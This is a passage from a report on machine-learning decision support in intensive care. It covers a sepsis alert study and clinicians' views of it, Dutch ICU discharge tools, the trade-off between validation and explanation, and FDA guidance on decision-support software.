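Staff ordered slightly more lactate tests and fluids, but no more antibiotics, and deaths did not clearly change. These figures give a 95% confidence interval for the change in hospital deaths from a decrease of about 2.3 percentage points to an increase of about 1.7, so the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit. According to *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, sepsis alerts in general have not reliably improved care or outcomes.

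The faster ICU transfers are the best evidence that the alert had an effect. The improvement was mainly in patients whom staff had not already suspected of having sepsis, whose median time to transfer fell from 24 hours to 8. These are the patients an alert should help. But Giannini and colleagues compared dozens of measures, some of which would differ by chance, and mortality did not fall in this group either.

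#### What the staff thought of it

Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed staff within six hours of each of 362 alerts:

| | Nurses | Doctors and other prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| Found something new after the alert | 24% | 13% |
| Thought the patient had sepsis | 13% | 40% |
| Did not change their view of the risk | 55% | 62% |
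| Said the alert changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Nurses answered the survey for about half of the alerts and prescribers for about 30%, so the true percentages could be quite different. An earlier report on the survey, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, gives some reasons for the low ratings. Staff complained that irrelevant findings, or abnormalities they already knew about, had set off the alert. Staff who liked the alert mentioned better communication within the team and closer monitoring.

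Giannini and colleagues think clinicians may have trusted the alert less because they could not see the reasons for it. They also blame the lack of a set response, the fact that the alert was sent only once, and the long gap between some alerts and the illness. The main cause they suspect is that the random forest seldom predicted anything the clinical team had not already predicted. Showing a threshold rule beside the alert might have increased trust, but it could not have changed how often the forest predicted something new to the team.

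### Why before-and-after results cannot isolate an explanation

The Philadelphia study is better than many before-and-after studies because the same forest selected the patients in both periods. But the first period ran from January to mid-June and the second from mid-June to early February, so the infections, staff and other hospital projects may have differed. The alerts also introduced a warning, a set of results and a request to examine the patient all at once.

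Adding an explanation to such a package makes its effect impossible to separate. Suppose a hospital introduces an alert with a threshold rule, and deaths among flagged patients fall from 10% to 8%. Any of these accounts would fit:

| | Effect of other changes | Effect of the warning | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account 1 | −1 point | −1 point | 0 |
| Account 2 | 0 | −2 points | 0 |
| Account 3 | 0 | +1 point | −3 points |

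In the first two cases, the hospital could drop the rule without losing anything. In the third, the rule makes the alert worth having, and the warning alone would do harm.

To separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the alert, a hospital would have to send every ward the same alert and randomly choose which wards also see the rule. Alternating weeks with and without the rule would not work, because doctors could still apply what they had learned from it in the weeks without it. Green and Mehr found that doctors performed equally well without their cards.

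### The Dutch tool for ICU discharge

Pacmed Critical is a gradient-boosted model for deciding when a patient can leave the ICU. Thoral, Fornasa and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning on AmsterdamUMCdb for ICU Discharge Decision Support*, developed the underlying model on patients admitted to one academic hospital from 2004 to 2016 and tested it on later patients there. According to Amsterdam Economic Board's *AI innovation can save lives in ICU*, doctors see the combined risk of readmission or unwanted death within a week of discharge, the factors behind that risk, and how it has changed over time. They therefore do not see a threshold rule.

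A team in Leiden tested the tool on its own patients and retrained it. *Predicting Readmission or Death after Discharge from the ICU* (2023) concludes that hospitals should consider both steps before using a model in a new setting.

Hospitals have adopted the tool faster than evidence about its effects has appeared. ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) reports that Santeon, a group of seven Dutch teaching hospitals, has been introducing the tool since 2023 and began using it more widely in 2024. The article gives no figures for readmissions, deaths or changed decisions.

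A study in Amsterdam and Leiden was meant to provide evidence about what happens when hospitals use tree-based predictions. According to the registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2022), it began in March 2022, planned to include 1,500 patients and was due to finish in June 2023. The entry has no results and has not been updated since August 2022.

The plan would usefully compare the model's predictions with the ICU doctors' own estimates for the same patients, which tests whether the tool provides information the doctors don't have. It would also count how often doctors changed a discharge decision after seeing the tool. But it would compare periods with and without the tool, so it could not show whether the listed factors add to the risk.

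Hospitals do not yet use the five Leiden readmission rules, according to ICT&health and van Elst (2026), in *LUMC ontwikkelt AI-model dat kans op IC-heropnames voorspelt en uitlegt*. Both articles misreport one of the rules, saying that patients whose white cell count rises in the last 24 hours are readmitted more than three times as often as average. The published rule requires a high mean count over that day, which a patient with a falling count can also have, and patients who meet it are readmitted about 2.3 times as often as average. Clinicians could misunderstand a one-line rule in the same way.

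### What else decides whether staff act

In Philadelphia, the median alert came about five and a half hours before severe sepsis or shock, but a quarter of the alerts came less than 45 minutes ahead and another quarter more than 45 hours ahead. A doctor who responds two days early finds a patient who looks well, and Giannini and colleagues point out that the value of extra tests, fluids or antibiotics is unclear at that stage. They suggest that alerts may be most useful just before or during a change in the patient's condition.

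False alarms limit how sensitive an alert can be. Giannini and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians receive more than 50 electronic alerts a day, most of which they decline, ignore or put off. To avoid adding many more, the team accepted that the forest would miss about three-quarters of cases. Even so, roughly seven in ten alerts were false by the study's definition. That many false alarms would give staff a reason to distrust later alerts, even if each one came with a clear rule.

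It matters just as much whether staff already know about the problem. In the alert period, 27% of flagged patients already had orders for at least two of blood cultures, lactate tests and strong antibiotics. A rule could at least save time in these cases, because a doctor who reads "systolic pressure below 90" and has just treated that low pressure can dismiss the alert in seconds. That would help on a busy ward, though it would not show up in patients' outcomes.

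*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of healthcare workers' views, found that they valued predictions when the alert came with a specific intervention, and also when the patient's data were hard to interpret.

*Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* compared a LightGBM model with doctors' past discharge decisions, without putting the model into use. In fewer than 10% of cases, the model rated a patient ready to leave at 8 am and the doctors did not. Two-thirds of those patients left later the same day. Most of the others stayed for planned procedures or consultations, so explaining to the doctors why the risk was low would not have freed those beds.

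The model looked more useful in the opposite case, when doctors discharged patients it had classified as not ready. These patients' rate of adverse events within 72 hours was seven times higher. A warning might have prompted doctors to reassess them, but only a prospective study could show whether another day in the ICU would have prevented the harm.

### What clinicians ask for

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The role of explanations in AI-generated alerts*, interviewed 14 clinical experts in Australian critical care. The experts valued explanations that were clear, plausible and actionable, especially in complex or unfamiliar situations. Explanations mattered most when a tool was new, and as people gained experience with it, they relied more on whether it had been useful. Accuracy and how well the tool fit into the working day also mattered.

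The interviews included cases where different explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. The clinicians did not much mind, as long as the alert was accurate. This is sensible when an alarm is only meant to bring someone to the bedside. It is riskier when the reason influences treatment, because one method may attribute the alert to the kidneys and another to the lungs, and a clinician who accepts either reason will not notice that at least one is misleading.

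Dutch clinicians wanted help deciding what to do next more than they wanted technical transparency, according to a reanalysis of interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts (Mingels and Penders, 2026). The clinicians asked how to act on a prediction within their existing routines, while the experts tended to offer technical details and performance figures. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a tool's errors.

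These are small groups describing their preferences, and the earlier experiments showed that preferences predict behaviour poorly. Meeting the request for actionable explanations also carries a risk, because staff may mistake a threshold for a treatment target. It would be safer to show the rule only as the reason for the alert and to add a separate instruction that clinicians have agreed on, such as "examine the patient within 30 minutes".

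### Validation against explanation

If staff mostly want accurate and timely alerts, developers might do better to focus on validation. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual prediction, and that thorough validation is a better basis for trust. People also tend to interpret whatever an explanation shows in a way that makes sense to them. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help.

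Much of the evidence from hospitals and experiments fits this view. The doctors in Vienna remembered trusting a chart of random values, and the Philadelphia alert's main weakness was probably that it added little to what staff knew. Running the random forest without sending alerts and asking staff what they already suspected could have revealed that weakness, but no explanation of the predictions would have.

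A dangerous model can still pass validation. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, which uses an explainable boosting machine, cites models that had learned dangerous correlations or racial bias without anyone noticing, and argues that readable models let users check for such faults. The asthma rule is the clearest case. It would pass validation in any hospital that treats asthmatics aggressively, but a doctor who reads it can quickly see the danger.

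The dispute is partly about what counts as validation. Comparing predictions with past outcomes cannot expose confounding by treatment. A randomised trial of the tool could, because it would measure what happens once the tool changes decisions. But a trial that uncovered the asthma problem would do so by harming asthmatics, so developers and clinicians should read the model before a trial starts.

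That argument supports readable models for the people who approve a tool, because they have time to examine every rule. It gives much less support to showing reasons during an alarm. The case against explanations is also weaker for a rule set such as Leiden's, because the rules are the model.

### What the FDA expects clinicians to be able to review

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria: it must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns; it must work with ordinary medical information; it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it; and it must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that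 they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the general method, the underlying data and the results of validation studies. The output should also include relevant information about the individual patient, such as missing values, but developers should avoid overloading the user. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

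Urgency overrides readability. The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which grows when people must act fast. Some of its examples are close to the tools in intensive care:

| Software | FDA's position |
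|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | No enforcement of device rules, if the software meets the other criteria |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Device |
| Uses the patient's record to detect sepsis and sound an alarm | Device |
| Uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of deterioration | Device |
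| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing the key variables | Device, although the decision is not urgent |

A sepsis alarm would therefore count as a device even if its entire model were one short threshold rule. This doesn't prohibit the alarm but does put it under the agency's oversight.

*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that the January 2026 revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but didn't change the FDA's overall approach. It also notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

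ICU discharge software might therefore count as a medical device even if its developer makes every threshold visible. Doctors usually have time to review a discharge recommendation, and a rule set like Leiden's would make its logic easy to check. But one of those rules uses the median respiratory rate over 24 hours, and the FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, which fails the first criterion. The rules that use the number of potassium or platelet tests could also be a problem, because the agency expects well-understood and accepted sources to support an input's relevance to patient care.
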